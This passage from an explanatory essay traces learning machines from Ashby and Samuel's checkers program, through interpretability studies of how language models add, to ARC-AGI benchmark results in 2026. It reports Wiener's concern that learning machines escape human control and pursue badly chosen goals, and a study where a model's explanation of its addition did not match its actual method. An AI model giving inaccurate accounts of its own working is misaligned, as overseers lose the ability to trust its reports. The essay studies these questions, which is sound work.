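W. Ross Ashby, a British psychiatrist and a pioneer of cybernetics, the study of control in animals and machines, described a version of this for machines that alter each other. In a 1956 paper in *Brains, Intelligence, Creativity, and Genius*, he treats two connected machines as a single machine whose state is the pair of their states. One unchanging rule takes each pair to the next. In another paper, summarised in *W. Ross Ashby, 1903–1972*, he showed how a system's organisation can *apparently* change if some of its variables move in steps. The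 scores in the counter game are such variables.

Every self-improving program can also be described as a fixed program acting on changing data. The same description fits a calculator and, if brains obey fixed physical laws, a child learning to read. It therefore cannot explain why the program and the child improve while the calculator does not.

The equivalence does show that "fixed program" needs a careful definition. If it meant that the lowest-level rules never change, every program would be fixed. It is more useful to ask whether experience changes the rules a system uses for the same task. Storing a number in a calculator's memory changes its data and what the recall key shows, but the calculator still multiplies 12 by 12 as it did before. The counter program, facing the same four counters, plays better after three games than it did at first. We can measure that difference without deciding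 which part of the machine is program and which is data.

The unchanging rules also limit what the program can improve. Like AlphaGo Zero, it cannot revise its own learning procedure, which here is rule 2. A programmer could also put rule 2 in the table, controlled by a higher rule. The Gödel machine, a theoretical design, could rewrite any part of its own code, including the part that does the rewriting, but even then *F* would stay the same.

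### Samuel's checkers program

In the 1950s Arthur Samuel, an engineer at IBM, built a program that learned to play checkers (draughts), a much harder game. In *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers* (1959), he estimated that exploring every path through a game would involve about 10⁴⁰ move choices. The program therefore looked only a few moves ahead, usually at least three and never more than twenty, and went further when captures were pending. It scored the positions it reached and worked backwards, assuming that the opponent would always choose the move that was worst for the program.

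The score was a weighted sum:

score = piece advantage + (*c*₁ × *f*₁) + (*c*₂ × *f*₂) + … + (*c*₁₆ × *f*₁₆)

Each *f* measures how the two sides compare on one feature of the position, and each *c* is the weight of that feature. The program learned the weights and chose which 16 of 38 features to use. When a feature repeatedly had the weakest record, the program moved it to the bottom of the reserve list and replaced it with the feature at the top.

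To adjust a weight, the program needed some sign that its scoring was wrong. Samuel got this sign by looking ahead, which makes a crude scoring formula more reliable. Suppose the formula gives a position 3 points, but a move later, after looking ahead, the program calculates a score of 7. The first score was probably too low, so the features that counted in the program's favour should have had more weight. This let the program learn during a game, without waiting for the result.

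Samuel had the program play against itself as two players, Alpha and Beta. Alpha changed its weights during each game, while Beta kept its weights fixed. If Alpha won, Beta received Alpha's formula. If Alpha lost three times, the program set Alpha's largest weight to zero to get it out of a dead end. The program played extremely poorly in the first seven games. By the end of 28 games, people were describing it as a better-than-average player.

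According to Samuel, the program learned to play a better game than its author could after only 8 to 10 hours of machine play. But after 28 games it still had not learned to win with two kings against one in a double corner. Samuel's sequel, *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers. II*, describes a much improved program that still could not outplay the masters. In a draft epilogue, *Some Experiments in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers* (1980), Samuel added that learning by adjusting weights had soon reached a plateau. Even players below master level later found ways to lead an improved version into positions it handled very badly. He called the program's progress "more a triumph of brute speed" than proof of the method's merit.

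Samuel supplied a great deal by hand, although he refused to give the program standard openings. He wrote the rules of the game, the method of looking ahead, the procedure for adjusting weights and the list of 38 features. He wanted the program to invent its own features but knew of no satisfactory way to make it do this. He also fixed the value of a king at one and a half ordinary pieces and decided that having more pieces than the opponent was good.

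Samuel also improved the learning procedure by hand. The first series of games was erratic, with one feature after another taking the largest weight. He found several causes. For instance, bad play by the opponent often misled the program, and the program credited positions that allowed a spectacular move instead of the earlier moves that had set it up. (The counter program makes a similar mistake when it marks down its good opening move.) After he changed the procedure, learning was much more stable in the next series.

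### Wiener and Samuel in *Science*

Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics, warned about machines like Samuel's. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, Wiener (1960) rejected the popular belief that a machine can produce only what someone has put into it. People who believed this assumed they could always intervene, so they dismissed the novelist Samuel Butler's prediction that machines might come to rule humanity. Wiener held that machines can "transcend some of the limitations of their designers" and that this can make them dangerous.

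As evidence for the first claim, he reported that learning machines could clearly beat their programmer at checkers after 10 to 20 hours of play, a little longer than Samuel's own figure. The machines showed originality both in their tactics and in the weights behind their strategy. He distinguished machines with a rigid policy from machines whose policy improves with learning, and saw no definite limit to how many further levels of this kind engineers could build.

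The danger came mainly from speed. Wiener granted that people may eventually be able to understand any machine, but perhaps only after it has finished its task. They may not know that they should switch it off until it is too late, just as a driver who reacts too slowly hits the wall even though the brakes work. Programming by learning makes this worse, because the designer cannot see many of the steps by which the machine reaches its conclusions.

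Wiener added that if people cannot intervene in time, they had better be sure they gave the machine the purpose they really want. In the story of the monkey's paw, a man wishes for £200 and receives it as compensation for his son's death. Wiener feared a similar outcome from machines that learned to fight wars by playing war games. If the rules for winning the game did not match what the country wanted, a machine might win on points and sacrifice everything else, including the country's survival.

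Samuel replied in *Science* that September. "A machine is not a genie," he wrote, in an extract quoted in Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes*. He argued that it has no will, and that except when it malfunctions, "nothing comes out which has not been put in". Any intentions it seems to have are the programmer's own, or subsidiary ones derived from these by rules the programmer specified. The version in Freethink's *AI doomerism isn't new. Meet the original alarmist* includes the words "Wiener, to the contrary", which name his opponent.

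"Nothing comes out which has not been put in" could mean that everything a machine does follows from its program and its inputs. This is true, as the equation with *F* shows, but the inputs include every game the machine plays and every move its opponents make, so the principle doesn't limit how good it can become. The phrase could also mean that a program cannot know anything its programmer does not, which Samuel's work disproves. He did not specify the correct weights because he did not know them. In the second series of games, he had chosen the wrong sign for many features, treating a strength as a weakness or the reverse, and the learning procedure corrected this after 13 or 14 games. Creative Computing (1977) rejects two conclusions people draw from the fact that programmers write the program: that it can be no more intelligent than they are, and that they can accurately predict what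 it will do.

Samuel's claim about intentions is stronger, since his program pursued only the goal he gave it. But this does not answer Wiener's worry about purposes, which assumes that machines will do exactly what people tell them. In an example from Samuel's own paper, reversing the sign of the piece-advantage term would make the program try to lose its pieces, and learning would make it "play a better and better give-away game". Learning makes a program better at pursuing its goal, even when that goal is a mistake.

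Wiener's argument also has a gap. He wrote that learning machines "escape from the completely effective control of the man who has made them". In checkers this means the man loses the game, but Samuel could still stop the program or restore an earlier set of weights by hand whenever he liked. The checkers results are evidence that a programmer can become unable to beat his machine, but not that he can become unable to switch it off.

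The argument from speed does not depend on learning either. One of Wiener's examples is a bottle factory programmed for maximum output. The factory fills up with bottles nobody will buy before anyone thinks of stopping it, and its owner goes bankrupt. A fixed program could do that. A machine that learns may also use tactics that nobody wrote down, so nobody can check them in advance.

Samuel never changed his mind. In *Artificial Intelligence*, Samuel (1962) called the field "neither a myth nor a threat to man". Commenting on an older paper by Wiener, Samuel (1981) accused Wiener of having developed an "almost paranoid obsession" with the dangers of automation in later life. But he agreed with Wiener's 1952 statement that the danger of machines is that they embody "our own stupidities and shortcomings". A war machine that pursues a badly chosen goal would embody such a shortcoming.

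Samuel and Turing differed more deeply about people. Samuel argued that anyone who thought a machine could act without instructions must believe either in magic or that the human will is an illusion and people are as mechanical as machines. Turing was more willing to consider the second possibility. He asked how anyone could be sure that their "original work" was not simply the growth of a seed planted in them by teaching.

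### Ashby's answer

In 1952 Ashby asked whether a mechanical chess player could outplay its designer. His question was based on an older one, whether a machine can show more design than its designer put into it. One famous argument for the existence of God assumes that it cannot. Ashby answered that a machine can, if its designer lets it use information from its own experience. The machine tries random variations and keeps those that work. The designer must know the rules and recognise a win, but need not know how to play well. The editor's introduction to *Brains, Intelligence, Creativity, and Genius* concludes that the true designer of such a machine is the human designer together with the environment that sends it information.

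The 1956 paper bases this argument on the view that intelligence is appropriate selection. Ashby held that producing ideas is easy and choosing among them is hard. A child doodling might write down cos²*x* + sin²*x* = 1 by accident. Ashby calculated that if the equation is encoded in 73 binary digits, the molecules in a cubic centimetre of air, moving left and right, produce that sequence more than 100,000 times a second. Children who learn mathematics write no more equations than before, but they stop writing the wrong ones.

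We can measure selection in bits, where each bit halves the number of possibilities. Someone who knows two plumbers and decides to call one of them makes a selection of one bit. A secretary who then finds that plumber's number among 50,000 in the directory makes a selection of 15.6 bits, so the small selection has led to a much larger one. Ashby used this example against the critic who argues that a machine "can select only what he has made it to select" and so can do no more than its designer. The designer chooses a machine that then does the selecting, much as a gardener picks a sieve instead of picking out each stone.

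Ashby had built a machine that worked this way, the homeostat. It consisted of four connected boxes, each with a needle. Whenever the needles failed to settle in the middle, the machine changed its own internal settings, drawing on about 300,000 random combinations until one kept them there. Ashby had not foreseen which combinations would succeed. Even so, Complexity Digest's *Principles of the self-organizing system* (2022) reports that he considered talk of self-organisation superfluous metaphysics. An upper level of the machine randomly rearranged a lower level, and nothing in it had an innate tendency to change. Ashby saw no conflict between this description and his claim that a machine can outdo its designer.

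But the method can be hopelessly slow. Suppose a solution has 1,000 parts, each with 100 possible settings. If only the complete solution gives any sign of success, there are 100¹⁰⁰⁰ combinations to try, too many for any computer. If each part can succeed or fail separately, there are only 100,000 settings to try, which would take a little over a day at one a second. Samuel's program needed the count of pieces for a similar reason, because the count showed whether a game was going well long before anybody won.

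Somebody also has to define success. Ashby hoped that selecting machines would one day solve social problems, and imagined asking one for a society with fewer than 100,000 unemployed, fewer than ten violent crimes a week and at least £500 a year for every family. A machine that selected only on these conditions would accept any society that met them, however terrible it was in other ways. Random variation and selection can supply knowledge that the designer lacks, but they do not correct a badly chosen goal.

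Even a calculator selects in Ashby's sense. When it shows the right eight-digit answer, it has picked one number out of 100 million, a selection of about 27 bits. But Ashby used the name "true selection-amplifier" only for a machine that selects over a wider range than its design covered. A calculator doesn't qualify, because its built-in method already covers every sum it can do.

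## How circuits, tables and trained networks add numbers

A calculator does every sum with one built-in method, but a machine that had no way of adding could display the same right answer. To find out how a machine reaches its answers, we have to look inside it. The sum 36 + 59 is small enough to follow through a calculator's circuit, a table of stored answers and a language model.

### Following the carry

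Many calculators store each decimal digit as four bits, worth 8, 4, 2 and 1, so 6 is 0110 and 9 is 1001. A row of small circuits called *full adders*, one for each column of bits, adds two digits. Each full adder receives a bit from each digit and a carry bit from the column to its right. It outputs 1 if an odd number of these three bits are 1 and 0 otherwise, and it carries a 1 to the left if two or more of them are 1.

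The calculator starts with the units. No column of 0110 and 1001 contains two 1s, so nothing carries and the result is 1111, or 15. That is too large for one decimal digit. Four bits have 16 patterns and a decimal digit needs only ten, so whenever a total exceeds 9 the circuit adds 6 to skip the unused patterns. This leaves 0101, or 5, and sends a carry to the tens, where the circuit adds 3 (0011), 5 (0101) and the carry:

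| Column | Bits of 3 and 5 | Carry in | Count of 1s | Writes | Carry out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1s | 1 and 1 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| 2s | 1 and 0 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| 4s | 0 and 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| 8s | 0 and 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The written bits, read from the bottom row up, are 1001, which is binary for 9, so the display shows 95. The calculator adds ten-digit numbers by repeating the same steps for ten digits instead of two.

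### Looking the answer up

The second machine looks up row 36 and column 59 of a table and displays the entry, 95, without carrying anything. There are 90 two-digit numbers, so the table needs 90 × 90 = 8,100 entries, which would fit on any phone. But there are 9 billion ten-digit numbers, and a table for those needs 8.1 × 10¹⁹ entries. At five bytes each, they would fill about 20 million hard drives of 20 terabytes. A computer writing a billion entries a second would take about 2,600 years to fill the table.

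This machine and the calculator give the same answers to two-digit sums unless something breaks. Their errors could then tell them apart, because a faulty adder makes many sums wrong while a wrong table entry affects only one.

The two machines are also more alike than they seem. A full adder has only eight possible inputs, so an eight-row table could replace it. Eight rows are enough for the calculator because it uses the same ones for every column of every sum.

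### Two routes to 95

The third machine, Claude 3.5 Haiku, learned to add during training, without anyone writing in a rule for addition. It is a small language model that the AI company Anthropic released in October 2024. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) describes how it does this sum. Single neurons in such a model tend to do several unrelated jobs, so the researchers built a substitute network out of 30 million units that are easier to interpret, which they call *features*. They traced which features led to the answer, then tested the result by changing those features in the real model.

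They found parallel routes. In one, which estimates the size of the answer, features for "something near 36" and "something near 60" lead to a feature for "the sum is near 92". In another, which handles the last digits, a feature for "ends in 6 plus ends in 9" leads to "the sum ends in 5". Together the routes give 95, the number nearest to 92 that ends in 5, without either one carrying a 1.

When Anthropic's researchers suppressed the features for a number ending in 6, the model output 98 with high confidence. The tens digit did not change, and the last digit was the one that 9 + 9 would give. By the same reasoning, suppressing the features for 9 should have produced 92, but the model output 91, so the explanation is incomplete.

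Lindsey and colleagues also asked the model how it had got 95. It described the school method of adding 6 and 9, carrying the 1, then adding the tens, but the same features as before had produced the answer. According to them, the mismatch arose because the model learned to explain sums by imitating explanations in its training text and learned to do them by a separate process. Its explanation is therefore poor evidence of its method, even if nothing in it was meant to deceive.

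Lindsey and colleagues say their tracing method gave them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that even their successes capture a small fraction of what goes on in the model. Some of the addition findings hold up in other work. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) reports the same types of feature in Meta's Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, where they were found in the model's own neurons without a substitute network.

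### Rules of thumb or a clock

Researchers have disagreed about whether to call this kind of addition an algorithm. Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, studied four language models and concluded that they use a "bag of heuristics" rather than a robust algorithm or memorised answers. One neuron, for example, responds to subtractions whose answer lies between 150 and 180, and slightly raises the score of every answer in that range. The right answer gets the highest score because many neurons add to it.

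The parts isolated in Llama3-8B account for 96% of the model's performance on problems it gets right, measured by the score it gives the right answer. Switching off all the neurons for one pattern reduced accuracy on problems that fit the pattern by an average of 29%, from 95%. The other heuristics still pointed to the right answer.

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, tested three models on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. GPT-J got 80.5% right, Pythia-6.9B 77.2% and Llama3.1-8B 98.0%. The researchers found that the models represent each number as a position on a line and on four circles, which repeat every 2, 5, 10 and 100 numbers. They call the combined shape a generalised helix.

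On the dial for 10, the number 36 points to 6. Adding 59 turns the pointer 9 steps further, to 5. On the dial for 100, adding 59 turns the pointer from 36 to 95. The researchers call this the "Clock" algorithm.

To test whether GPT-J represents numbers as a helix, the researchers gave it a sum with the wrong first number, then overwrote the model's internal state for that number. Copying in the state from the correct sum raised the right answer's score. Copying in only the helix had about 86% of that effect at its strongest, compared with 37% for a polynomial curve. The researchers could not find the step that combines two helices into one, but they suspect the model uses trigonometric identities such as cos(*a* + *b*) = cos *a* cos *b* − sin *a* sin *b*. Their proposed method of addition, called the clock, explains Llama3.1-8B less well than the other two models.

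Later work on that model suggests that the two accounts are compatible. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) identified 28 neurons in one layer that fall into groups, one for each dial. Each neuron responds to a simple repeating pattern, much like a heuristic, and together the neurons in a group point to the sum on their dial. Switching off all 28 cut addition accuracy from 95% to 24%. Switching off all the other neurons in that layer instead left accuracy at 86%, although the other layers were still working.

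The same neurons help answer questions about months, weekdays and hours. To find the month six months after August, the model adds 6 and 8 to get 14, and later layers convert 14 to February. When Feucht and colleagues copied the relevant part of the model's internal state from this question into an ordinary addition problem, the model tended to answer 14. It often computed the right total even when it named the wrong month.

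Claude 3.5 Haiku reuses its addition features even when the text contains no explicit addition problem. In one academic citation, it had to predict the year in which volume 36 of the journal *Polymer* appeared. The journal was founded in 1960, so the answer is 1959 + 36 = 1995, and the feature for "ends in 6 plus ends in 9" was active again. Replacing it with the feature for "ends in 9 plus ends in 9" changed the prediction to 1998. A person using a calculator would have to recognize that they needed to add 36 and 59, then type in the sum.

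### Where a learned carry slips

Longer sums show a weakness. Wen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *The Shape of Addition*, had Qwen3-4B, a small open model, add three ten-digit numbers. The model writes its answer from left to right, so it needs each carry before it has written the digits that produce it. Wen and colleagues found that it represents the carry as a continuous quantity, which they model as:

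carry = the whole-number part of (Φ + noise)

Here Φ (phi) is the total of the next column to the right divided by 10, plus the total of the column after that divided by 100, and so on. In 36 + 59 the units add up to 15, so Φ for the tens is 1.5 and the carry is 1. The noise is typically about 0.05, far too small to push 1.5 up to 2 or below 1. But if Φ were 0.98, the noise would create a false carry about a third of the time. The model's mistakes do cluster where Φ is near a whole number, and most of them make a digit wrong by one.

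In their test, the model got 86.26% of digits right. A correction method that read the column total and the carry as separate values from the model's internal state raised this to 89.56%. When the researchers supplied the true carry and read only the column total from the model, accuracy reached 96.0%, so the carry is the main source of error.

The voltages in a calculator are noisy too. Engineers set the levels for 0 and 1 so far apart that noise rarely turns one into the other, whereas Φ can take any value.

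Not all systems that learn may have this weakness. In *Separators Make Carry Propagation Learnable* (2026), a small network learned multiplication from examples with a space before each digit of the answer, and it developed an explicit representation of the carry. *Convergent Evolution* (2026) reports that how numbers are split into pieces in a network's input affects how the network learns to represent them. Qwen3-4B is also far smaller than the leading models of 2026, so its error rate is a poor guide to theirs.

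### Block's conversation machine

The table for ten-digit sums is a small version of a machine that Ned Block described in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981). Block argued against the idea that intelligence is simply the capacity to respond sensibly to whatever anyone types, a refined version of the Turing test.

People can type only a finite number of different conversations in an hour. Block imagines a huge team of programmers who record every one in which at least one side's remarks are all sensible. Each time a person types a sentence, a machine finds the recorded conversations that begin with everything said so far, picks one and prints its next line. The machine would answer sensibly whatever the person typed, yet Block holds that it "has the intelligence of a toaster". If he is right, intelligence depends on the process that produces behaviour as well as on the behaviour itself.

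One objection is that this reasoning would deny intelligence to every machine that people design. Block replies that a machine with its own means of learning and solving problems would have its own intelligence, whereas any pun the table machine makes was thought of by a programmer. His main reason for calling the table machine unintelligent is that its processing is so elementary, so a table that came about by cosmic accident would be just as unintelligent. Chollet's complaint about chess programs, by contrast, depends on where the skill came from.

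Another objection is that the machine could not exist. Block supposes that there are 10¹⁵ meaningful sentences of 20 words and that an hour's conversation contains 100 sentences. That makes 10¹⁵⁰⁰ possible conversations, more than the number of particles in the universe. Block answers that the machine only has to be logically possible. He is arguing against a claim about what intelligence *is*, and one conceivable case of sensible behaviour without intelligence is enough to refute it.

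Block also suggests ways to shrink the machine, such as limiting its vocabulary to 850 words or using a few conversational tricks to cover gaps. With these, the machine might imitate an ordinary, easily distracted person for a while, but Block concedes that they only delay the table's explosive growth. For a long enough test, the table might collapse into a black hole.

A critic could therefore amend the definition to require sensible answers without an exponentially growing search. Block replies that this concedes the argument, because it makes intelligence depend partly on what happens inside the machine. *Behaviorism and psychologism*, a later reply to Block, disputes an earlier step in his argument. It argues that the machine's linguistic behaviour, not its inner process, shows that it lacks intelligence.

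Block's answer works against a definition, but the objection about size still matters when we judge real machines. Nobody could build the full table even for ten-digit sums, so a machine that gets arbitrary ten-digit sums right must be using a method more compact than a table of whole answers. Varied enough behaviour is therefore evidence about a machine's method, although a partial table might pass a short or predictable test.

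### What the method leaves open

A compact method is not necessarily an intelligent one. A calculator's method of adding is more compact and reliable than any that researchers have found in these language models, but it is about as elementary as looking up an entry in a table. The 28 neurons from Llama-3.1-8B would be a poor adding machine if removed from the model, and they would have little claim to intelligence either. The case for calling the model intelligent depends on the rest of the network, which can apply the same addition to a question about August. Chollet would consider even that only a skill program, and tracing one sum cannot show whether the model could learn a new task from examples in its prompt.

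We can learn even less about a system's danger from how it adds. The same adding circuit could be used in a toy or a hospital infusion pump. To judge the risk, we would have to know what the answer controls and whether anyone checks it before it is used.

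## Tests of learning in models whose weights do not change

A language model with frozen weights can still pick up a rule that first appears in its prompt. Suppose a user types "tiger: 5r", "moon: 4n" and "basket: 6t", and then "piano:". Each code gives the number of letters in the word and then its last letter, so a capable model will answer "5o". Nobody trained the model on this code, and if the user had typed only "piano:", the model would have had no basis for that answer.

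Researchers call this *in-context learning*. A model's *context* is the text it works from: the user's prompt, the model's own earlier replies, and anything the surrounding software adds, such as the contents of a file. Leaving aside random choices between words, we can write:

output = *f*(*W*, *C*)

Here *W* is the weights, *C* is the context and *f* is the calculation the network performs. The model produces a small piece of text, the software adds it to *C*, and the network runs again on the longer text with *W* unchanged. Each run combines information from different parts of the text, so the network's internal response to "piano" depends on the three examples before it.

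When the session ends, the software clears *C*, and the next session starts without the code. The user could save a note, "number of letters, then last letter", and paste it into a later prompt. An agent can do the same by saving the note to a file. The lesson then lasts as long as the file is kept and its contents are put back into the context. Part of a lesson can also disappear during a session, because the software has to drop or shorten older text to keep the context within its maximum length.

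### Where the learning happens

A frozen model's context plays the same role as the table of scores in the program that learned the counter game. After three examples, the model and its context together respond differently to "piano:", although the weights have not changed. Whether a frozen model learns therefore depends partly on whether "the model" includes its context.

A harder objection is that the model may not have learned a rule from the three examples. Its training text probably contained many puzzles about counting letters, so the examples may only have indicated which familiar rule to apply. To exclude this possibility, a test needs rules that are unlikely to have appeared in that text.

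Chollet designed the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC) for this purpose and published it in 2019 alongside the definition of intelligence as efficiency in gaining skills. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the player has to work out the rule that turns the input grid in each pair into the output grid. In an invented example, every input contains several hollow rectangles, and every output is the same picture with the largest rectangle filled in yellow. The player then has to produce the output for a new input. *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) reports that people take about 30 seconds on average to solve a puzzle from the first version of ARC and about 300 seconds for one from the second, ARC-AGI-2.

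Some systems do change their weights to solve these puzzles. In *test-time training*, a system trains on the examples in the test before it answers. This method reached 53.5% on the first version in the 2024 contest. Vakde's *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents* describes a small network that started untrained and learned from the puzzles, without the answers to the test grids, in an hour and a half on one graphics card. But the highest scores have gone to general-purpose language models that reason in text before answering. ARC Prize's *Results* lists OpenAI's GPT-6.2 at 98.5% on the first version and 95.8% on the second.

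These scores are weaker evidence of learning than they look. A developer can have a model invent millions of similar puzzles, check the solutions automatically and train the model on the successful reasoning. Most of the skill is then already in the model's weights before the test begins. The ARC Prize Foundation believes that this happened with the first two versions of ARC, by accident or on purpose. During one of the foundation's tests, Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think used ARC's own numbers for colors, 3 for green and 6 for magenta, although the prompt mentioned neither ARC nor the numbering.

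### Games without instructions

The third version, ARC-AGI-3, came out in March 2026 and replaced the puzzles with games. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours and can press a few keys or click on a cell. Nobody explains what the keys do, which shapes matter or how to win, so the player has to find out by acting and watching what changes. Each game has several levels, and the later ones combine rules from the earlier ones. Most of the games are private, and the foundation made these unlike the 25 public ones so that practice on the public games would help less.

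The score measures how quickly a player learns, counted in actions:

level score = (actions a typical successful person needed ÷ actions the model needed)²

If a person needs 10 actions and the model needs 100, the model scores (10/100)², or 1%. A model that uses fewer actions than the human figure can score slightly more than 100% on a level, but not on a whole game. Later levels count for more, and in a five-level game the last level makes up a third of the score. Only moves that affect the game count as actions, so thinking does not lower the score.

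Ten members of the public tried each game, and the foundation used a game only if at least two of them finished every level. This is what the foundation means when it says humans can solve 100% of the games. An ordinary player would score well below 100%. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates that the average human tester scored 48% on the public games.

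At launch the best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.50%. The official test stops a model once it has used about five times as many actions as a typical person. A model that finished every level just inside that limit would score (1/5)², or 4%, so Opus 4.6 must have left most levels unfinished.

### Eight months of scores

The scores rose quickly. From September 2026, ARC Prize reported two kinds of score. The *standard* setup gives every model the same simple interface. The *adapted* setup, which ARC Prize calls the Provider Adapter, lets a model use the memory features its developer built.

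| 2026 | Model | Standard | Adapted |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.50% | |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| October | Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| November | Claude Fable 5.2 | 79% | 97.7% |
| November | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |

*Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives the standard figure for Fable 5.2. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026), a report on the results that ARC Prize released in December, gives 81.2%. ARC Prize's own table lists 97.72% for the model without naming the setup, but a figure so far above the standard one must come from the adapted setup. Of the two November models, Fable 5.2 therefore leads on the standard setup and GPT-6.2 Astra on the adapted one.

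ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that, in the adapted setup, the model used fewer actions than the typical successful person on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize had expected people to still need fewer actions than models, even once models could finish the games. However, the model's best run cost $18,817, or about $340 for each of the 55 games, while ARC Prize paid its human testers about $13 a game.

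A score does not show how a player worked out the rules, so *How Humans Learn Unfamiliar Worlds* (2026) records what people say as they play and compares it with matched runs by AI agents. GPT-6 Astra's notes partly show its method. It invented a shorthand for each game, such as "extend8 to3; retract10 to2", a plan for moving two coloured mechanisms in order. When ARC Prize also let it write and run code, it built a maze solver for one game, then added programs for combat and moving guards as it encountered them. It is very unlikely to have learned these rules in training, because the game's designers had tried to make the game unlike any other.

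### What the adapted setup added

In July, after GPT-5.6 Sol had scored badly, OpenAI described the problem with the official setup. The model reasons privately before each move, and the official software discarded that reasoning as soon as the model had moved. The model could still see its past moves and some brief notes, but it had to work out the game again at every turn. Once the record exceeded 175,000 characters, the software also deleted the oldest part.

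OpenAI changed both settings. It kept the model's private reasoning from one move to the next and replaced deletion with *compaction*, in which the model summarises a long record and continues from the summary. The score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model wrote about one sixth as much text. ARC Prize later built the adapted setup around the same two features.

In ARC Prize's tests of GPT-6 Astra, this memory of earlier work improved the score more than extra reasoning at each move did. On the standard setup, the score ranged from 17.5% to 62.7% depending on how much reasoning the testers allowed. On the adapted setup, it stayed between 96.7% and 99.9%, even with the reasoning setting at "none".

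OpenAI argues that its settings are fairer because it trains and sells its models to work this way. A person playing one of these games does not forget every plan after each key press. On this view, the standard score mostly measures how well a model copes with that handicap.

Critics reply that the higher score belongs to the model and software together. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* summarises the point as "Same weights, different scaffolding, different score." According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize defended its standard setup as fair because models from different companies are hard to compare unless they all use the same interface. It also believes that a future AGI should be able to solve the games by deciding for itself what to write down. ARC Prize cannot read the private reasoning that the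 adapted setup carries forward, so outsiders cannot fully check what the model remembered.

The critics have a stronger case against software that people design specifically for these games. When the foundation tested one such program with Opus 4.6, the score on a variant of one game rose from 0% to 97.1%, but on another game it stayed at 0%. In *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues reached about 99% on the public games in July by having models write each game's rules as a program, test the program against what had happened, and plan with it. People supplied that scientific routine, and the public games are easier than the private ones. The adapted setup only keeps or summarises what the model has already produced, without supplying a strategy, and it works the same way for any long task.

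The standard score is more useful for comparing companies' models. The adapted score is better evidence on whether a system with frozen weights can learn an unfamiliar game, and it shows that it can. Both scores depend on what the software lets the model keep, so neither measures the weights alone.

Chollet's formula also counts what a system brings to a test, but ARC-AGI-3 counts only the actions taken during it. A person brings a childhood of handling objects, and a model brings its training, which may include many similar games. The score therefore shows how fast a system learns during the test, but not how much that speed depends on earlier practice. Marcus (2026), in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, calls the model a genuine advance, but says the key question is how robust its ability is and expects many problems with open-ended real-world tasks. ARC Prize does not claim that the model is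 AGI either, because the benchmark's games have fixed rules and definite endings.

### The zero for long-term memory

A year before these results, Dan Hendrycks and colleagues had listed lasting memory as a separate part of general intelligence in their definition. *A Definition of AGI* takes its list of abilities from a leading psychological theory of human intelligence. It divides long-term memory into *storage*, the ability to keep learning new information, and *retrieval*, the ability to recall stored knowledge fluently without inventing things.

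*A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) gives detailed scores for OpenAI's GPT-4 and GPT-5. Both received full marks for holding text in working memory, which stores information during a task, but zero for long-term storage, whether the test was to remember associations, meaning or exact wording. On retrieval, both were fairly fluent but received zero for avoiding invented answers.

Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, objects that the scheme gives this failure too little weight. Each of the ten abilities counts for 10% of the score, so a system that remembers nothing between sessions loses only ten points. Reynolds doubts that such a system is generally intelligent, and says that current models "fake persistence" by using long contexts and searching outside documents.

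Calling note-taking "fake" learning seems too harsh for facts, since an engineer who looks up a customer's settings in a file can use them as well as one who knows them by heart. Notes work less well for skills that nobody can put into words. AlphaGo Zero's three days of practice produced millions of small adjustments to its weights, and a page of written advice on Go would be a poor substitute. A system that relies on notes also needs a way to choose what to write down, find the right entry months later and make room for it in the context.

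### Learning that lasts

*Continual learning* means that a system learns while in use and keeps both what it learns and its older abilities. The obvious method is to change the weights, but a network that trains only on new material tends to get worse at what it could do before, a problem called *catastrophic forgetting*. Another difficulty is that a company runs the same weights for many customers, so a lesson from one of them would either reach everyone or require a separate copy of the model.

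The products and contest entries of late 2026 mostly avoid the problem by storing text. OpenAI says that ChatGPT and its coding agent Codex keep their reasoning during a conversation and summarise it when it gets too long. Some chatbots also save notes about a user and add them to later conversations. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes an agent that scored 75.56% on the public leaderboard of the ARC-AGI-3 contest. The agent tries a few actions at a time and records confirmed rules, rejected guesses and reusable scripts in files, which it can still use when its context fills up and it has to start a new one. It never trains on the test games. Faisal reports that Alexis Fox and colleagues, who won the contest's prize for research papers, gave a model a complete record of what it had seen and done and let it search that record with code.

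People can also use a model's experience to change its weights later. Frieder's software records the agents' sessions exactly so they can be used for training. After six hours of play, one of the chosen contest entries switched to weights produced by further training, which did not use the test games. AI companies work on a larger scale. According to ARC Prize's table, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 in July, GPT-6 and GPT-6.1 in September, and GPT-6.2 in November. Someone who always used the latest model would have seen it improve over those months, but the next version would have learned from that person's sessions only if OpenAI had included them in its training.

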